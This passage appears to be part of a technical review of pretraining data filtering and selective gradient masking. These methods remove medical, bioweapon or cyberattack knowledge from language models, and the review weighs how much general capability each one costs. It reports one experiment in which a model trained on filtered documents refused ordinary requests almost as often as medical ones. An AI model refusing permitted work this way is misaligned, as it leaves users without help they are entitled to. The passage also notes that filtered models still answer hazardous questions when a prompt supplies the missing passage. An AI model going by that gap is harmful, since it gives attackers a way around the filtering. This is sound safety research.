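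For the 1.8-billion-parameter model, removing medical tokens caused a slowdown of more than 7,000 times on medical text, compared with about 30 times for filtering documents. In this kind of training, the number of tokens grows in proportion to the number of parameters, so compute grows with the square of model size. The model trained with token removal therefore predicted medical text about as well as a 22-million-parameter model trained on unfiltered data, and the model trained on filtered documents did about as well as an unfiltered one with about 330 million parameters.

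The figure of 7,000 is uncertain. By the same reasoning, the largest unfiltered model used only about 890 times as much compute as the smallest, so the 7,000 figure appears to depend on extending the fitted curve below the smallest model. A slowdown of several hundred times is better supported.

Loss can also overstate how much knowledge a model lacks. A model that was never trained to produce medical words gives them a low probability, regardless of what else it has learned about the subject. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that this favors loss masking, so they also tested their largest models on questions. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. When asked how adults usually get botulism, the model trained with loss masking listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes.

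The slowdown on medical text grew with model size for both kinds of filtering. Filtering was much less effective when it started late. In models with up to 521 million parameters, starting 40% of the way through training reduced the slowdown by a factor of about ten.

### The cost to biology

To compare token filtering with document filtering, Rathi and Radford trained 521-million-parameter models with filters that dropped between 3% and 50% of all tokens. They plot the biology losses as curves without giving a figure for each level. At the same loss on medical text, token filtering always left a lower loss on biology than document filtering. Stricter filters raised the loss on biology and other subjects too, although larger models offset some of the increase by learning more from the remaining text.

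For the 1.8-billion-parameter models, the paper reports "no noticeable degradation" on multiple-choice questions about biology, other sciences and non-scientific subjects, although the caption of its results chart mentions a slight reduction in biology after token filtering. On Alpaca, a set of everyday requests, the filtered models did very slightly worse than the unfiltered one, but this comparison used only one training run of each kind.

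The choice of test questions reduces the measured drop in capability. Rathi and Radford count MMLU's virology questions as medicine, so they treat a lower score on them as a success, whereas Li et al. treated it as collateral damage from RMU. Rathi and Radford also removed medical tokens from the biology papers they used to measure loss. This separates the intended effect from the unintended one, but a biologist using the model on whole papers would notice both.

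Document filtering also made it harder to teach a model to refuse only medical questions, a problem multiple-choice tests would not detect. The models were trained to refuse medical questions and answer everything else. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. The model trained with token removal refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing ordinary requests notably more often.

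However, token filtering makes distinctions within the filtered subject harder. In a test on 61-million-parameter models, probes on the filtered model separated medical from non-medical text about as well as probes on the unfiltered model, but they were much worse at telling neurology from infectious disease. Developers would therefore have trouble training a filtered model to discuss one of these topics and refuse the other.

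### Deep Ignorance

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered hazardous biology itself from the training data and used larger models. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters, each on 550 billion tokens. The final stage of training, which covered the last 50 billion tokens, used more instructional and specialist text.

The main filter discards every document that contains at least two terms from a list of hazardous terms. It removed 8.42% of the documents in the first stage of training and 9.36% in the last. A weaker version used a language model to check the flagged documents in the last stage and removed only 4.96% of that stage's documents. The checking took less than 1% of the compute used for training.

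*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) cites a precision of 44% for the filter of O'Brien and colleagues, so more than half of the documents the filter flagged were harmless. To compensate, O'Brien and colleagues replaced the discarded documents with ones that contained terms on the list but that the language model had approved. The filtered models were therefore still trained on about as much scientific text as the unfiltered one.

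The unfiltered model answered about half of the WMDP biology questions correctly. That score overstates its knowledge, because always choosing the longest answer gets 46% right. O'Brien and colleagues therefore used 868 questions that other models could not answer from the options alone, and a second test in which the model never sees the options together. The filtered models scored at chance on the second test, and above chance but below the unfiltered model on the 868 questions.

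General ability hardly changed on tests of 53 non-biology MMLU subjects, high school and college biology, common-sense reasoning, and predicting the last word of a passage. O'Brien and colleagues describe the effects as minor and find no net loss outside biology. They left virology and medical genetics out of the biology test because these subjects overlap with WMDP. As in the medicine study, the measured loss therefore excludes the subjects where scores were most likely to fall.

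The filtered models could still answer hazardous questions when the prompt contained a passage with the answer. An attacker who can supply the passage could exploit this, but a developer could also use it to reduce the loss of capability. For example, a company that runs the model on its own servers could give approved biologists access to a database of the missing material and withhold it from everyone else.

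### Anthropic's filtering experiment

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models at Anthropic, one with documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and one without. They describe the model size only as "medium". Both models in a pair saw the same number of documents, because the researchers drew the filtered set from a larger pool.

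Filtering reduced accuracy on WMDP from 33.7% to 30.8%. Chance is 25%, so the model lost 2.9 of its 8.7 points above chance, or 33%. Each score has a stated uncertainty of 0.4 points. If those are standard errors, the true loss is probably between about 22% and 44% of the above-chance score.

Chen and colleagues found no significant drop in MMLU scores, including on chemistry and biology questions, or in how well the model predicted prose and code. Mathematics scores were noisier, falling at some filter settings and rising at others. When the filter was too aggressive, chemistry and biology scores fell most. They chose the reported setting from several they had tested, so the result may look slightly better than it would on new questions.

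The result shows that filtering can remove a third of this measured knowledge with little loss of other capabilities, but it provides little evidence about removing the other two thirds. Removing more would require a stricter filter, and the additional text it removed would probably be closer to ordinary science.

A more accurate classifier did not always make a better filter. A classifier based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best at identifying hazardous documents in a synthetic test set. But when the researchers used it to double-check documents flagged by a smaller classifier, the WMDP score of the model trained on the filtered data rose slightly instead of falling. They suggest that real training documents differ too much from the synthetic ones.

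### Selective gradient masking

Filters inevitably miss some hazardous text, and a large model might learn a lot from a little. Shilov and colleagues tried to solve this problem by training on all the text but confining the hazardous knowledge to a small part of the network, which they could then delete. In every layer, their method sets aside a few attention heads and hidden units for the unwanted subject. It treats three kinds of text differently:

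- Text labeled as unwanted changes only the parameters set aside for it. The method calculates all the updates as usual, then sets the others to zero.
- On a sample of text labeled as safe, the method switches those parameters off, so the rest of the network learns to work without them.
- All other text trains the whole network normally.

After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero. Unlabeled hazardous text tends to change the same parameters, because the network already uses them for that subject.

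The first test tried to remove Spanish from models with up to 64 million parameters, trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. When 20% of the Spanish text was unlabeled, the 64-million-parameter model learned roughly as much Spanish from those 144 million tokens as an ordinary model would from 965,000, or 0.7% as many. With a filter, the unlabeled text would have had its full effect. The share that leaked through was smaller in larger models, but even the largest model was tiny by current standards.

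This protection made the model somewhat worse at English. With 1% of the Spanish text unlabeled, its loss on English matched that of a filtered model 80% of the way through training.

In the second test, Shilov and colleagues removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. They compared their method with a weak filter, which dropped only biology articles, and a strict one, which also dropped medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The table gives the share of effective compute each model lost.

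| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95–96% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 95–96% | 67% | −15% |
| Selective gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

A loss of 95% is a 20-fold slowdown, and a loss of 99% is a 100-fold slowdown. The two filters therefore had about the same effect on biology as Rathi and Radford's document filter had on medicine. Gradient masking removed more biology than either filter, but it also reduced capability in related subjects much more than the weak filter did. Whether the extra removal is worth that reduction depends on how dangerous the remaining biology is.

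Even with the weak filter, the model lost 7% on related subjects, although the filter kept every article classified under them. Biology articles help a model predict medical ones, so some of that loss was probably unavoidable. I(T;K|S) describes this effect for removed facts.

The negative numbers mean that filtering improved general knowledge. All the models trained for the same number of steps, so those with filtered data trained on more text about history, geography and culture. Biology made up only 3.7% of the tokens, so dropping it left room for 3.8% more of everything else, which accounts for less than half of the 10% gain. The rest could come from capacity that the model no longer used for biology, or from errors in the fitted curve. If those errors amount to several percentage points, the 5% cost of gradient masking is uncertain too.

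A developer might also want to keep the full model for trusted users. The settings in the table would work badly for this, because the model had lost 85% of its effective compute on biology even before the deletion. With looser settings, the loss was 30% before the deletion and 88% after it, so the public version would have kept more biology than a model trained with either filter.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

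In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI used a similar approach on a far larger model. Moonshot AI's public download page for the model, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed cyberattack material from the training data before release. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, compared with 33% for the previous model, Kimi K3.

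The cut doubled the model's task failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. The released model still scored 48 points higher than K3, compared with 57.5 points higher for the uncut version.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more post-training, the stage after the initial training on large amounts of text. If the company removed cyberattack material only from post-training, the model still has whatever K3 had learned about hacking. That would be quite different from training a model from scratch without the material.

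K3.1 Pro was better at ordinary coding than the previous model, K3, scoring 61.2% to K3's 55.95% on the company's own test of long programming tasks. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, K3.1 Pro scored 65.7%, close to the 66.4% scored by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

Neither comparison shows how much the cut reduced the model's capability. K3 had much less post-training, so the gain of 5.25 points shows only that the extra training outweighed any damage. Measuring the reduction would require the coding score of the version that reached 90.5% on the hacking test. If that version had scored 63% on the long programming tasks, the cut would have lowered the score by 1.8 points, even though the released model beat its predecessor.

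### What "no noticeable degradation" can establish

If a model trained on filtered data keeps its other abilities, that result puts an upper limit on the unavoidable cost of leaving the knowledge out. The limit is lower when the tests can detect smaller losses.

MMLU has 454 questions on high school and college biology. For a model that gets about half of them right, the standard error of the score is 2.3 points, and the difference between two such models has a standard error of up to 3.3 points. A real loss of 6 points, about a quarter of the model's score above random guessing, could therefore easily be mistaken for sampling noise. The standard error of the difference is somewhat smaller if both models tend to miss the same questions.

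Using all of MMLU reduces the uncertainty to about a fifth of that, but it also makes the damage look smaller by averaging in less affected subjects, as it did for RMU. Damage is also hard to measure in small models, because a model that scores just above chance on a subject has little measurable knowledge to lose.

Loss on a large body of text can reveal much smaller changes than a multiple-choice test can. With β at 0.05, losing 5% of effective compute raises the loss by 0.26%, which such a test would almost certainly miss. The same amount of damage could therefore appear as no drop in test scores in one study and as a 5% compute penalty in another. Chen and colleagues measured loss on prose and code, where damage to chemistry or biology knowledge is least likely to show.

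Even precise measurements that use medicine, Spanish or Wikipedia's biology articles as convenient substitutes for weapons knowledge may overstate or understate the capability lost by filtering out weapons knowledge itself. Hazardous text is rarer than medical text, so a perfect filter would remove less. But the loss could be larger if hazardous text is harder to separate from legitimate research than medicine is from general biology. The boundary questions that Diamant and colleagues wrote for unlearned models would test filtered models more rigorously than high school biology questions do.

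The capability lost to filtering could also change with model size. Larger models can learn from fewer examples, and Rathi and Radford warn that very capable ones might acquire a dangerous ability from the few examples that a filter misses. Developers would then need stricter filters, which discard more harmless text. But larger models are also better at learning the permitted subjects from the remaining text. Among the experiments here with a disclosed model size and an unfiltered model for comparison, the largest model had 6.9 billion parameters, about one four-hundredth as many as Kimi K3.1 Pro.
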